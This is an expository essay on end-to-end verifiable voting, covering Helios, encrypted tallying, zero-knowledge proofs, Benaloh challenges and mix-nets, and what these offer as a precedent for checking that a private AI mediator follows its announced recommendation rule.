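# End-to-end verifiable voting as a precedent for private but checkable AI mediation

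## What an election and a mediator both have to prove

End-to-end verifiable voting systems let each voter check her own ballot and let anyone check the count, while individual votes stay secret. The cryptographer David Chaum suggested in 1981 that cryptography could secure elections. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) credits the first designs that took account of real polling stations to separate work by Chaum and Andrew Neff in 2004. Working systems followed, including Helios, which runs over the internet, and Scantegrity, which uses paper ballots.

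In game theory, a mediator takes private reports from several agents and sends each a private recommendation on how to act. It follows a recommendation rule, which is an announced procedure, possibly using random draws, for turning reports into recommendations. Software already does something close to this. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) gives the example of RealPage, whose program combined nonpublic data from competing landlords and recommended apartment rents. (Regulators have worried that such services help competitors share information, so a mediator that works as promised for its clients may still be bad for everyone else.) An AI system could fill the same role, and the agents who relied on it would want to know that it followed its announced rule. Its operator could not show them this by opening the files, because the files contain the agents' private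 reports.

### A game that needs a mediator

Two players choose at the same moment whether to dare or to yield. If both dare, each gets 0. If only one dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both yield, each gets 6.

Without help, the players have three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing alone. In two of them, one player always dares and the other always yields. In the third, each dares with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of about 4.67, lowered by the occasional crash.

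A mediator can do better by randomly drawing one of the three pairs without a crash (both yield, only the first dares, only the second dares), each with probability 1/3, and telling each player only their own instruction. A player told to yield knows that two pairs are possible and that the other player dares in one of them, so the chance of facing a daring opponent is 1/2. Yielding then gives 6 or 2, an average of 4, while daring gives 7 or 0, an average of 3.5. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, so daring gives 7 and yielding gives 6. Both players therefore obey, and each expects (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5. Robert Aumann introduced this kind of arrangement in 1974 under the name correlated equilibrium.

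If the mediator published the draw before the players moved, to prove its honesty, then one time in three both players would see that both had been told to yield. Each would then dare, to get 7 instead of 6. A player told to yield obeys only because the other might have been told to dare, and publication removes that doubt. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, works through the same game with other payoffs and finds the same weakness. Mutual yielding is the wisest pair of moves, but players who expect it will dare instead. Publishing the draw after the moves would not cause this problem in a game played once, but it would do harm if the reports contain secrets that still matter after the game, such as a firm's costs.

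Secrecy lets the mediator cheat. Suppose it secretly favours the first player, picking "only the first dares" half the time, "only the second dares" one time in six and "both yield" one time in three. The first player's average rises to about 5.83 and the second's falls to about 4.17. The second player still does best by obeying, and anything it sees in a single round could also have come from the honest rule. One round therefore cannot expose the bias, though several hundred might.

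The players in this game have nothing to report. Roger Myerson added reporting in 1982. In his version, as *The power of mediators* (2025) describes it, each player sends private information to the mediator over a private channel and receives a recommendation the same way. As *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) explains, players can send false messages or empty ones, so a rule works only if nobody gains by departing from it. Dai and Merotto study the temptation to misreport first and then disobey the recommendation.

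Private channels can also encourage honest reports. In Dai and Merotto's model of firms that set prices and know only their own demand, public messages between the firms convey nothing useful whenever equilibrium prices exceed the common marginal cost. A mediator can sometimes do better because it can make what a firm learns depend on what that firm reported. A firm that reports low demand sometimes learns that all the others have low demand, which makes up for the lower prices its rivals will charge. With public messages, this reward for honesty disappears because a firm hears every message regardless of what it reported.

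### The same conflict in elections

An election has to convince the losers. In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) name two conflicting aims: convincing evidence that the outcome is correct, and assurance that no evidence exists of how any given person voted. They also require that no voter, official or machine be trusted automatically. Either aim is easy to achieve without the other. Keeler and Smyth (2026) point out in *Secrecy and Verifiability* that signed ballots would make the count trivial to verify but reveal how each person voted, while counting votes inside a sealed black box would keep them secret but give nobody a way to check the result.

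Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-end verifiability*, a pamphlet for election officials and policymakers, build up to the solution in steps. First, officials post every voter's name beside her vote, which lets everyone check everything but leaves nobody any privacy. Next, they replace the names with pseudonyms. This is a little better, but a voter can still reveal her pseudonym to someone who pays or threatens her, and the authority can cheat by giving one pseudonym to two people who are likely to vote alike. Both would find "their" vote on the list, and the authority could fill the spare line with any vote it liked. In the last step, officials post each vote in encrypted form beside the voter's real name.

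Encryption keeps votes secret, but the voter can no longer read her own ballot on the list, and the public can no longer add up the votes. Most end-to-end verifiable systems therefore need three checks, whereas signed ballots could be checked by reading and counting them.

The cast-as-intended check tests whether the recorded ballot contains the voter's choice. Only the voter can perform it, since only she knows her choice, and she has to do it while voting, before the result is known. In one common method, the Benaloh challenge, she can make the device open an encrypted ballot to show that it encrypted her choice correctly. She then discards that ballot and makes a new one.

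The "recorded as cast" check confirms that the ballot a voter cast is the one on the public list. She takes home a receipt with the encrypted ballot, or a code derived from it, and looks for the match on the list. Somebody else can do this for her, because the receipt does not show how she voted. The receipt must hide her vote because the secret ballot requires that she be unable to prove it to a buyer even if she wants to, a property called receipt-freeness.

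"Tallied as recorded" means that the result follows from the listed ballots. Anyone with a computer can check this, including someone in another country who took no part in the election.

The names of these steps vary between papers. Bernhard and colleagues write "collected" for "recorded", and *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021), a paper on voting by mail, uses "counted as cast" for the last step. Who can verify each step matters more than its name. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* separates what one voter can verify about her own ballot, what voters can verify by cooperating, and what any observer can verify alone for the whole election. It also requires that observers can confirm that every ballot came from an eligible voter. Otherwise, officials could add fraudulent ballots and still pass all three checks.

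Individual checks protect the whole election only if enough people make them and the system cannot predict who will. The number need not be large. If a device miscodes one ballot in a hundred and 300 voters test it at random, the chance that every test misses the fault is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. But Benaloh and colleagues state that an election provides no meaningful evidence if people could have verified it but did not. A mediator between two agents is in a worse position because there is no crowd of others checking it.

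None of the three checks requires anybody to read the voting software. Ronald Rivest and John Wack call a voting system software independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome, and *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) presents end-to-end verification as one way to achieve this. Software independence is probably the most attractive feature of the precedent for a mediator built on an AI model, because nobody can audit the model line by line. The agents would check the mediator's outputs rather than its program.

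### What the cryptographic tools guarantee

The checks rest on a small stock of tools, and each guarantees less than its name may suggest.

In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. Voting systems add fresh randomness to every encryption so that two ballots for the same candidate look different. Otherwise, someone could encrypt each candidate's name and compare the results with the published ballots. This secrecy depends on certain computations being too difficult to carry out, so someone with better computers in thirty years might be able to decrypt ballots published today. Bernhard and colleagues use the term "everlasting privacy" for secrecy that does not depend on such difficulty.

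A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret, so that when its owner reveals the secret later, others can check that it has not changed. Digital commitments are mathematical, but a sheet of paper can serve the same purpose. In Scantegrity, the printer fixes the link between codes and candidates before the voter marks anything, and those running the system cannot later claim that the paper was different. A commitment shows only that a value did not change, not that it was right to begin with or that a supposedly random value was random.

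A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Keeler and Smyth illustrate this with a colour-blind person who has a red ball and a green ball that feel identical. The colour-blind person hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks a friend whether they changed places. A friend who saw no difference would be right half the time, and would have less than a one in a million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row. The colour-blind person ends up convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red. In an election, the statement is that the announced totals follow from the encrypted ballots. Even a flawless proof of that does not show that they are the right ballots.

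Whoever holds the private key can read the votes, so election designers split it among trustees, people or bodies who each hold part of what decryption requires. In Keeler and Smyth's example, any three of five trustees can decrypt, so two corrupt trustees learn nothing but three can read everything. If three lose their shares, nobody can decrypt the result. The trustees can also generate the key jointly, so that no single party ever has all of it. Splitting the key protects secrecy but doesn't affect whether the count is correct, which is checked using the proofs.

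The checks all depend on the bulletin board, a public, append-only list of election data that shows everyone the same contents. If the operator could show each voter a private version with her ballot on it and show auditors another, every check would pass and the result could be false. Keeler and Smyth note that formal security definitions typically assume an honest board, so an election has to ensure separately that everyone sees the same contents.

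### How far the comparison goes

| Election | Mediation |
|---|---|
| Voter | Agent |
| Ballot | Report |
| Counting rule | Recommendation rule |
| Election authority | Mediator |
| One published result | A different private recommendation for each agent |

The first four rows apply to mediation fairly easily. An agent can check that its encrypted report contains what it meant to submit and that the report reached the list. It may even be better able to make these checks than a voter. Bernhard and colleagues observe that people cannot produce or check digital signatures unaided, whereas a company or a software agent can.

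The last row shows the main mismatch. An election ends in one public result that anyone can check the proof against, but a mediator produces no such result. Each agent must be convinced that its own recommendation came from the announced rule, applied to the actual list of everyone's reports, without seeing the others' reports or recommendations. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, state the secrecy half of this standard as cryptographers do: agent *i* should learn its intended value, *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>*), and nothing about the others' inputs beyond what that value reveals.

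Randomness makes a mediator's work harder to prove. Counting the same ballots always gives the same totals, but the rule in the dare-or-yield game can give a different pair each time, so a proof has to cover the draw as well as the arithmetic. Dodis and colleagues ask how two players can pick a random pair from a known list so that each learns only one half of it. If the two halves of every pair are the same, this is ordinary coin-flipping, which needs no secrecy. An election result resembles this easier case because everyone sees the same totals, but most mediators face the harder one, where the halves can differ and each player must see only their own.

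One response is to remove the mediator. Dodis and colleagues prove that two players with limited computing power can reach any correlated equilibrium payoff by running a cryptographic protocol between themselves before they play. Some of the zero-knowledge proofs they use resemble those for mix-nets, the chains of servers that shuffle encrypted ballots. But Hubacek, Nielsen and Rosen (2013), in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, show that for some two-player games no such protocol works without empty threats, meaning punishments that a player would not want to carry out. For games with more players, Abraham and colleagues give conditions under which private messages among the players can replace the mediator, even when nobody knows what the deviators want. Withstanding one self-interested deviator takes four players if messages arrive on schedule, and five if they may be delayed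 arbitrarily. A mediator that agents can check is therefore still worth having, at least where such protocols cannot replace it.

### What would count as evidence

Verifiable voting has a record that checkable mediation lacks, including proofs and security reviews. A proof shows what a protocol can achieve if its assumptions hold, for example, that the board is honest or that fewer than three trustees collude. Keeler and Smyth point out that a secure scheme does not guarantee a secure voting system, and security reviews examine the gap between the two. A working attack proves that the reviewed version of the system is insecure, but finding none is weaker evidence of security, because the review may have been too short.

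Experiments with voters test whether people carry out the checks and notice when one fails, which no theorem covers. Early results were poor. Ali and Murray report that only a very small percentage of voters in trials verified their votes, and *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* concludes that the average voter will almost certainly not understand how the verification works. However, a laboratory election has no stakes, so voters may behave differently in a contested one.

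Real elections involve officials, printers, deadlines and complaints, so they show whether a system can run at all and what goes wrong when it does. An election that passes without complaint is weak evidence of security, since it may not have been attacked or nobody may have checked. There are fewer examples from auctions and other mechanisms outside politics, but they come closest to the mediator's problem, because some of them must keep bids secret and still prove that the announced rule picked the winner and the price.

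## How Helios proves a count over encrypted votes

Helios is a website where any group can set up an election and any observer can audit the result. Adida claimed no new cryptography in *Helios* (2008). He combined known protocols with ordinary web programming, so voters need only a browser. The system is a good first case for anyone designing a checkable mediator because the rule it applies to its secret inputs, counting them, is very simple.

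### The path of one ballot

The organiser writes the questions, lists the voters and then freezes both. Helios computes a hash of the frozen data, a short string that would change if anyone altered a question or a name. It emails each voter this hash, a password and a link to the ballot. The link is the same for everyone, so opening it does not identify the voter.

The link loads the whole ballot into the voter's browser. The page then contacts no server until she submits her vote, and she can switch the browser to offline mode to make sure. After she ticks her choices, the page encrypts them with the election's public key and displays a hash of the encrypted ballot, which serves as her tracking number.

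The voter can either audit the ballot or seal it. If she audits it, the page reveals the random numbers it used, she checks the encryption with separate software, and the page encrypts her choices again with new random numbers. If she seals it, the page erases her choices and the random numbers and keeps only the encrypted ballot. She logs in only after sealing the ballot. The server then posts the encrypted ballot beside her name on the bulletin board and emails her the tracking number so she can look for the ballot there.

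When voting closes, the server publishes the result with its proofs, and anyone can download the data and check the result. The 2008 version shuffled the encrypted ballots, as a mix-net does, and then decrypted them one by one. With 500 voters and two questions, proving the shuffle took the server three hours, and a full audit took four hours.

Helios 2.0 adds up the votes while they are still encrypted and decrypts only the totals. Adida, de Marneffe and colleagues give two reasons for the change in *Electing a University President using Open-Audit Voting* (2009). The first is that addition is easier to implement efficiently, which also makes it easier for outsiders to write their own checking programs. The second is that the Belgian university that wanted to use Helios weighted votes differently for different groups, and the shuffling version could not apply those weights without revealing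 how each group had voted. Their new program tallied 1,300 ballots a minute on an ordinary laptop, including the checks on each ballot's proofs.

### Adding votes while they stay encrypted

Helios uses a variant of ElGamal, a public-key encryption scheme. All its arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means dividing the result of each multiplication by the prime and keeping the remainder. Helios 2.0 used a 2,048-bit prime, which has more than 600 digits. The example here uses 23.

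The number 2, called the generator, is public. Its powers modulo 23 repeat after eleven values, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. The secret key is 3, and the public key is 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. Computing the public key from the secret key is easy, but for numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponent from the public key on an ordinary computer.

To encrypt a vote *m*, the voter's browser picks a random number *r* and computes the pair (2<sup>*r*</sup>, 2<sup>*m*</sup> × 8<sup>*r*</sup>). Suppose three people vote on a proposal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

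| Vote | Random number | First part | Second part | Encrypted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 | 2 × 8<sup>2</sup> = 13 | (4, 13) |
| 0 | 5 | 2<sup>5</sup> = 9 | 1 × 8<sup>5</sup> = 16 | (9, 16) |
| 1 | 1 | 2<sup>1</sup> = 2 | 2 × 8<sup>1</sup> = 16 | (2, 16) |

The factor 8<sup>*r*</sup> masks the vote. Because 8 is 2<sup>3</sup>, the mask equals the first part of the pair raised to the power 3, so whoever holds the secret key can compute the mask and divide it out.

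Anyone can now multiply the three encrypted votes together, part by part. The first parts give 4 × 9 × 2 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 3. The second parts give 13 × 16 × 16 = 3,328, which leaves 16. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so (3, 16) is an encryption of the sum of the votes. The keyholder computes the mask 3<sup>3</sup> = 27, which leaves 4. Dividing 16 by 4 gives 4, or 2<sup>2</sup>, so the count is 2, and nobody has decrypted any individual vote.

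Decryption produces 2<sup>2</sup> rather than 2, so somebody still has to find the exponent. The difficulty of finding exponents protects the secret key, but here the exponent cannot exceed the number of voters, so a computer can search for it. Even with the large weights in the Belgian election, Adida and colleagues could recover exponents of up to 42 bits in under ten seconds.

The total itself reveals information about individual votes. In the example, the person who voted no can tell from the total that the other two voted yes, and no encryption could have prevented this. Large elections seldom have this problem, but a mediator with three agents would have it all the time.

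A ballot with several candidates holds a separate encrypted 0 or 1 for each, and Helios multiplies the encrypted votes for each candidate separately. This works well for elections whose result is a sum. Bulens, Giry and Pereira, in *Running mixnet-based elections with Helios*, say it works poorly for long candidate lists and special rules for filling in the ballot, and they built a shuffling variant for those cases. Most recommendation rules are not sums. The mediator in the dare-or-yield game, for example, has to draw one of three pairs at random and split it between the players. It could reuse the proofs that Helios attaches to encrypted data more easily than the method Helios uses to add votes.

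### Proving the decryption

The keyholder in the example announced that the mask was 4. If it had announced 8 instead, the division would have given 16 / 8 = 2 = 2<sup>1</sup>, and the count would have dropped to 1. Outsiders cannot recompute the mask, because they lack the secret key.

They do know that the public key 8 is the generator 2 raised to the secret power. The keyholder therefore has to show, without revealing that power, that the mask 4 is the number 3 (the first part of the combined vote) raised to the same power. Helios does this with a four-step proof that David Chaum and Torben Pedersen published in 1992.

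1. The keyholder picks a random number, say 5, and keeps it secret. It publishes two commitments, 2<sup>5</sup> = 9 and 3<sup>5</sup> = 13.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 4.
3. The keyholder multiplies the challenge by the secret key, adds its random number and publishes the response: 5 + 4 × 3 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks two equations. The first is 2<sup>6</sup> = 9 × 8<sup>4</sup>, and both sides come to 18. The second is 3<sup>6</sup> = 13 × 4<sup>4</sup>, and both sides come to 16.

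With the false mask 8, the right-hand side of the second equation would be 13 × 8<sup>4</sup>, which comes to 3, and the proof would fail.

Choosing different commitments hardly helps a cheat, because with a false mask it can answer at most one challenge for each pair of commitments. If it could answer two challenges for the same pair, dividing one set of equations by the other would yield a single exponent that links 2 to 8 and also links 3 to the announced mask, so the mask would be correct. In the example, the cheat would succeed one time in eleven. Helios 2.0 used 256-bit exponents, so the chance of success there is about 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>.

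The proof hides the key because the random number 5 masks the response. A stronger reason is that anyone can produce a transcript that passes the checks without knowing the key, by choosing the challenge and response first and then working backwards to commitments that fit. A transcript that anyone could have made up cannot reveal anything about the key. It is convincing only if the commitments were made before the challenge.

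In later versions of Helios, several trustees share the key. Suppose one trustee picks the secret 1 and another picks 2. They publish 2<sup>1</sup> = 2 and 2<sup>2</sup> = 4, and their product, 8, is the election's public key. To decrypt (3, 16), one trustee publishes 3<sup>1</sup> = 3 and the other publishes 3<sup>2</sup> = 9, each with its own Chaum-Pedersen proof. The product of 3 and 9 is 27, which gives the mask 4 as before, without anyone ever having held the full key. Each trustee must also prove that it knows the secret behind its public piece. Otherwise, the last trustee to publish could choose a piece that cancels out the others and leaves it in sole control.

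Under this arrangement, every trustee must help decrypt the result, so one lost key share makes it unreadable. This happened in the International Association for Cryptologic Research's 2025 election. Adida and colleagues considered a version in which some trustees could be absent but found it harder to implement securely.

### Proving that a ballot holds 0 or 1

Since nobody decrypts individual ballots, a voter could encrypt 5 instead of 1 and cast five votes. She could also encrypt −1 for a candidate she dislikes to cancel someone else's vote. The total would look normal, and the proof of decryption would pass, because the trustees would have decrypted the sum correctly.

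Each encrypted vote therefore comes with a proof, made by the voter's browser, that it holds either 0 or 1. For example, the no vote (9, 16) used the random number 5. If it holds 0, then 9 is a power of 2 and 16 is the same power of 8. If it holds 1, then 9 is a power of 2 and 16 divided by 2, which is 8, is the same power of 8. Chaum and Pedersen's proof handles claims of this form, with *r* as the secret exponent. But only one of the two claims is true, and the browser must not reveal which.

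The browser proves the true claim honestly and fakes the false one by working backwards from a challenge it chooses. This is safe because the two challenges must add up to an overall challenge, which the browser learns only after it has fixed all its commitments. If the overall challenge is 9 and the browser chose 4 for the fake proof, it must answer 5 in the honest one.

| | "The vote is 0" | "The vote is 1" |
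|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 8 and 6 | 16 and 9 |
| Challenge | 5 | 4 |
| Response | 6 | 2 |
| First check | 2<sup>6</sup> = 8 × 9<sup>5</sup> = 18 | 2<sup>2</sup> = 16 × 9<sup>4</sup> = 4 |
| Second check | 8<sup>6</sup> = 6 × 16<sup>5</sup> = 13 | 8<sup>2</sup> = 9 × 8<sup>4</sup> = 18 |

Both columns pass, and nothing in them shows which one the browser faked. If the ballot held 5, both claims would be false, so the browser would have to fake both columns. It would have to choose both challenges in advance, and they would add up to the overall challenge only by luck.

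Another proof covers each question as a whole. Without it, a voter could give every candidate a valid 1 in a race that allows only one choice. The browser multiplies her encrypted votes for that question and proves that the result encrypts a permitted total, with one column for each permitted total. Helios omits this proof in approval voting, where she may support as many candidates as she likes.

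A mediator could require the same kind of proof from its agents, for example that a reported cost lies within an agreed range. The proof would not show that the report was truthful.

### A hash in place of a live verifier

The proofs described so far require someone to supply random challenges. An election may have thousands of observers, some of whom arrive years later. A recording of someone else's session would not convince them, because the two parties could have agreed on the challenges beforehand.

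Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir avoided this problem in 1986 by having the prover compute the challenge itself, as a hash of its commitments. The output of a good hash function is unpredictable, so the prover cannot predict the challenge before fixing its commitments, and changing a commitment changes the challenge. Anyone can later recompute the hash and repeat the checks.

A dishonest prover can still make as many attempts as it likes in private, publishing nothing until a challenge happens to suit it. It would need about eleven attempts if there were eleven possible challenges, but with 2<sup>256</sup> it would never finish. For this reason, Adida warns that the method is safe only when a single attempt has a negligible chance of success.

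The contents of the hash also matter. The Helios version 3 specification hashes only the commitments. The version 4 draft (Helios, 2012) adds the encrypted vote, the election's hash, and the question and choice numbers, because a proof with so little context could be swapped for another. Attackers could use the omission in version 3 to forge proofs. According to Keeler and Smyth, the developers never released version 4.

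The hash also weakens the claim that the count needs no trust. Benaloh (2006) points out in *Simple Verifiable Elections* that with live random challenges, accuracy depends only on statistics, whereas with the hash it also depends on cryptography. He considered the added assumption relatively weak.

Because these proofs are published, a single competent auditor can repeat the count on her own computer and expose a false result. She recomputes the election's hash, checks the proofs on every ballot, multiplies together the encrypted votes for each candidate and checks each trustee's proof. Then she uses the trustees' numbers to decrypt the combined votes and confirms that the results match the announced totals.

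### Testing the device that encrypts

All these proofs would pass even if the browser page had encrypted a 0 for a voter who chose 1, because the ballot would be valid and the sum correct. Only the voter could know that anything was wrong, but checking the encryption requires arithmetic on 600-digit numbers, which she cannot do in her head.

The Benaloh challenge gets round this by having the device encrypt the ballot before it asks whether the voter wants to cast it. If she says no, the device must open the ballot by revealing the random number. Suppose it showed her (4, 13) and she had chosen 1. It reveals 2, and any other computer can confirm that 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 and 2 × 8<sup>2</sup> = 13. Had the device encrypted a 0 with the same random number, she would be holding (4, 18), and the device could not pass this off as a 1 by revealing a different random number, since only 2 produces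 the 4. The encrypted ballot therefore commits the device to the vote inside it.

The order matters because a device that could predict a test would encrypt that ballot correctly. Benaloh observes that a device that cannot predict when cheating is more likely to succeed can do no better than cheat at random. Helios therefore delays the login and lets people who have no vote in the election prepare and test ballots.

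The voter has to discard the tested ballot because its random number proves what it contains. If she could cast it, she could sell her vote and prove to the buyer how she had voted. She can then test or cast her next ballot. She never tests the ballot she casts, so her confidence in it comes from the risk that a test would have exposed any alteration by the device.

Suppose the device alters *k* ballots and voters test each ballot with probability *a*. Each altered ballot goes undetected with probability 1 − *a*. If the tests are independent, all *k* go undetected with probability (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *a* = 5% and *k* = 50, this is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%.

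The number of voters does not appear in the formula, so the protection is much better in large elections. In *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing*, Benaloh (2007) estimates that if people check even 1% of ballots, a device is very unlikely to alter more than a few hundred undetected. By the formula, 500 alterations would all go undetected less than 1% of the time. In an election with 100 million ballots, a few hundred alterations would almost never change the result. In a club election with a margin of 39 votes, switching 20 would be enough, and if people checked 1% of ballots, all 20 would go undetected about 82% of the time.

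A mediator between two agents may need to alter only one report, and at a testing rate of 5% a single alteration escapes detection 95% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, an agent would have to test 19 of every 20 encryptions, at moments the device could not predict. No voter would tolerate this, but a software agent might. It could also avoid the problem by encrypting its report itself. Benaloh rejects that option for voters because their own computers may carry viruses, and because people who control the encryption can prove to a vote buyer how they voted.

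The formula assumes that the tests are independent of anything the device can observe, and in practice they may not be. If everyone who tests does so once and then votes, a device can encrypt the first ballot correctly and alter the second. If most testers pick the first candidate on the list because they are only trying the system, the device can alter only votes for other candidates. A corrupt Helios server could identify people by asking for the login first, which they might not notice, or by their internet addresses, as Adida concedes.

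The other assumption is that somebody notices and reports each failed test. If half of the failures go unreported, the effective rate in the example falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance that all 50 alterations go undetected rises from 8% to 28%. A report may also be inconclusive. If a device opens a ballot for the wrong candidate and the voter says she chose someone else, an outsider cannot tell whether the device cheated or she clicked on the wrong name.

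Voters also have to run the check on a different computer. Adida and colleagues warn that a virus written for the purpose could change a vote and then fake every check made on the same computer. Helios 2.0 does little to counter this threat. Any organisation can host its separate checking page, so voters can choose whom they trust to check a ballot, but the page does not protect a voter who opens it on the infected computer.

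### What voters still have to trust

Adida argues that if every part of such a system is corrupt, it can protect either the integrity of the count or the secrecy of the votes, but not both. He chose integrity for Helios. In the 2008 version, the server held the only key and could read every vote, but it could not fake the count without a high risk that auditors would catch it. Adding trustees improved secrecy while keeping integrity the priority, since even if all the trustees conspire, they cannot prove a false total.

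The integrity guarantee also depends on voters checking their ballots. The 2008 server knew every password, so it could cast ballots in the name of people who had not voted or replace a ballot after receiving it. The proofs would all still pass, because the fraud would happen before the count began. To catch such fraud, Adida relied on voters to look up their tracking numbers, and on auditors to republish the list and contact people on it.

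Posting real names helps with this because outsiders can ask a listed person whether she voted. But it also lets anyone who breaks the encryption decades later learn how she voted. Helios therefore lets organisers publish aliases instead, though outsiders then can't tell whether an alias belongs to a real voter.

Agents using a mediator might prefer the reverse of Adida's choice, with privacy ahead of integrity. A firm may lose more if its costs leak to a competitor than if it receives one biased recommendation, while a voter in a low-stakes election may suffer little from a leaked ballot.

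Adida did not try to prevent coercion and recommended Helios only for elections where coercion is not a serious concern, such as those of student governments, clubs and open-source projects. When someone votes at home, another person can always be looking over her shoulder. To make the point, the 2008 version included a button labelled "Coerce Me!", which prepared an email containing the voter's choices and the random numbers. The voter could then cast that same ballot.

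Helios also shows the tracking number before the voter decides whether to cast her ballot. In a 2007 paper, Benaloh explains how a coercer could use this. The coercer tells the voter to make a ballot for his candidate and cast it if the number is odd. If the number is even, she must have the ballot opened and cast a second one. Suppose she secretly encrypts her own choice instead. If the number is odd, she can cast the ballot safely. If it is even, she cannot have the ballot opened, since that would expose her. She can make a second ballot for his candidate and pretend that she made it first, but this works only if its number is also even. The coercer therefore catches her when the first number is even and the second is odd, which happens a quarter of the time. Benaloh prevents this in polling stations by having the printer hide the number until the voter has decided. Adida left this precaution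 out of Helios because he expected little coercion.

To justify building a verifiable system that did not protect voters from coercion, he asked what else an online group could check. Publishing the source code would not be enough, because a voter cannot tell which program the server is running. She also cannot watch officials carry a ballot box across a room. She sees only what goes into the system and what comes out. Clients of a mediator that runs on its operator's machines would be in the same position.

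## How mix-nets and Scantegrity use random audits

Adding up encrypted votes, as Helios 2.0 does, works only when the result is a sum. For other rules, somebody has to see the individual inputs without learning who sent them. A mix-net makes this possible, but a server that hides how it rearranged the ballots can also replace some of them. Random audits make the server reveal part of its work, and the server cannot predict which part.

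### Breaking the link between voter and vote

Chaum proposed the first mix-net in 1981, for anonymous messaging in general and for voting. In his design, as described in *Randomized Partial Checking Revisited* (Khazaei and Wikström, 2013), each sender encrypts her message once for every server, like a letter inside several sealed envelopes. The first server removes the outer layer from every message, shuffles the messages randomly and passes them on. Each later server does the same with the next layer, and the last one publishes the plain messages. Removing a layer makes a message look completely different, so an outsider cannot match a server's outputs to its inputs.

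In this design, every extra server adds a layer to the ballot. Park, Itoh and Kurosawa avoided this with re-encryption, which changes how a ballot looks without removing anything from it. In the small Helios example, with generator 2 and public key 8 modulo 23, the pair (4, 13) was an encrypted 1. To re-encrypt it, a server picks a random number, say 4, and multiplies the two parts by 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 and 8<sup>4</sup> = 2, which gives (18, 3). This amounts to adding an encrypted zero, so both pairs decrypt to 1. The server needs only the public key. With numbers of realistic size, nobody who lacks the random number can tell which input became (18, 3).

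Suppose three servers shuffle 500 ballots, and the first and third share all their data. Together they can trace each voter's ballot forward to the middle server and each decrypted vote back to it. If the middle server keeps its shuffle order and random numbers secret, every ballot that went in could be any of the 500 that came out. A voter's privacy therefore depends on only one server being honest, and she doesn't have to know which one.

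This assumes that nobody decrypts the ballots before the shuffle, when they are still linked to the voters' names. The 2008 Helios server could have done so.

One honest server protects secrecy, but any other server in the chain can still corrupt the count by replacing ballots. Replacing a ballot can also expose someone's vote. In an attack that Khazaei and Wikström credit to Pfitzmann, the first server takes the encrypted ballot of a voter it wants to spy on, raises both parts to a power such as 3, and substitutes the result for another ballot. Using 3 triples the vote inside, so if a 3 appears among the decrypted votes, the target voted 1. Officials would notice the strange vote, but the target's vote would already be exposed. The first version of Helios therefore gave auditors time to check the shuffle before it decrypted anything.

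A voter can use a similar trick to learn how someone else voted. In *Making Mix Nets Robust For Electronic Voting By Randomized Partial Checking*, Jakobsson, Juels and Rivest give the example of a voter who suspects that another voter has written in "Julius Caesar". He re-encrypts that person's ballot and submits it as his own. If the name appears twice in the results, he was right. To prevent this, voters must prove that they know what their own ballots contain. A mediator would need the same rule. Otherwise, one firm could submit a copy of another's encrypted report and learn about that report from the recommendation it gets back.

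### Extra shuffles as proof

The first Helios used a method that Kazue Sako and Joe Kilian published in 1995. According to Khazaei and Wikström, it was the first to let outsiders verify an entire shuffle. After the real shuffle, the server shuffles the original ballots again with a different order and different random numbers. Adida calls this second shuffle a shadow mix. The server then receives a random bit. If the bit is 0, it reveals the whole shadow mix. If the bit is 1, it reveals the steps that turn the shadow output into the real output.

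Suppose the real shuffle moves the ballot (4, 13) from line 1 to line 3 and re-encrypts it with the number 4, giving (18, 3). The shadow mix moves it to line 2 and re-encrypts it with the number 1, giving (8, 12).

- For the bit 0, the server reveals that line 1 went to line 2 with the number 1.
- For the bit 1, it reveals that line 2 of the shadow corresponds to line 3 of the real output, with the number 3. Anyone can confirm that 8 × 2<sup>3</sup> leaves 18 and that 12 × 8<sup>3</sup> leaves 3.

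Either answer alone is harmless, because the server chose the shadow mix at random. Both answers together would show that line 1 became line 3, so the server never gives both for the same shadow mix.

If the server replaced a ballot in the real shuffle, no shadow mix can pass both tests, because an honest shuffle of the original ballots can't match the false output. The server has to guess in advance which test the random bit will select, and it will be right half the time. With *t* shadow mixes and a fresh bit for each, the server escapes detection with probability 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. Helios used 80 shadow mixes, which makes that probability about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>.

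Helios needed many shadow mixes because it took the challenge bits from a hash of those mixes, the Fiat-Shamir method. A dishonest server could therefore keep generating new mixes in private until the hash gave bits that hid its cheating. With only ten shadow mixes, this would take about a thousand attempts.

The odds of detection do not depend on the number of ballots, so replacing one report out of three would be just as risky as replacing 500,000 votes out of a million. That makes the method attractive for a mediator with few clients, but it is slow. In Adida's test with 500 voters, one shuffle took 133 seconds, and the proof took three hours because it required eighty more shuffles at that speed.

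Shuffling also cannot hide a ballot whose contents identify the voter. On a long ballot, a voter may be the only person to give a particular combination of answers, so Helios shuffled the answers to each question separately. A mediator would have more trouble splitting up a firm's report, and a detailed list of costs might identify the firm even without its name.

### Opening half the links

Jakobsson and colleagues wanted a check that needed less computation and would work with almost any encryption scheme. In their method, randomized partial checking, each server shows what it did with about half of its ballots, chosen at random.

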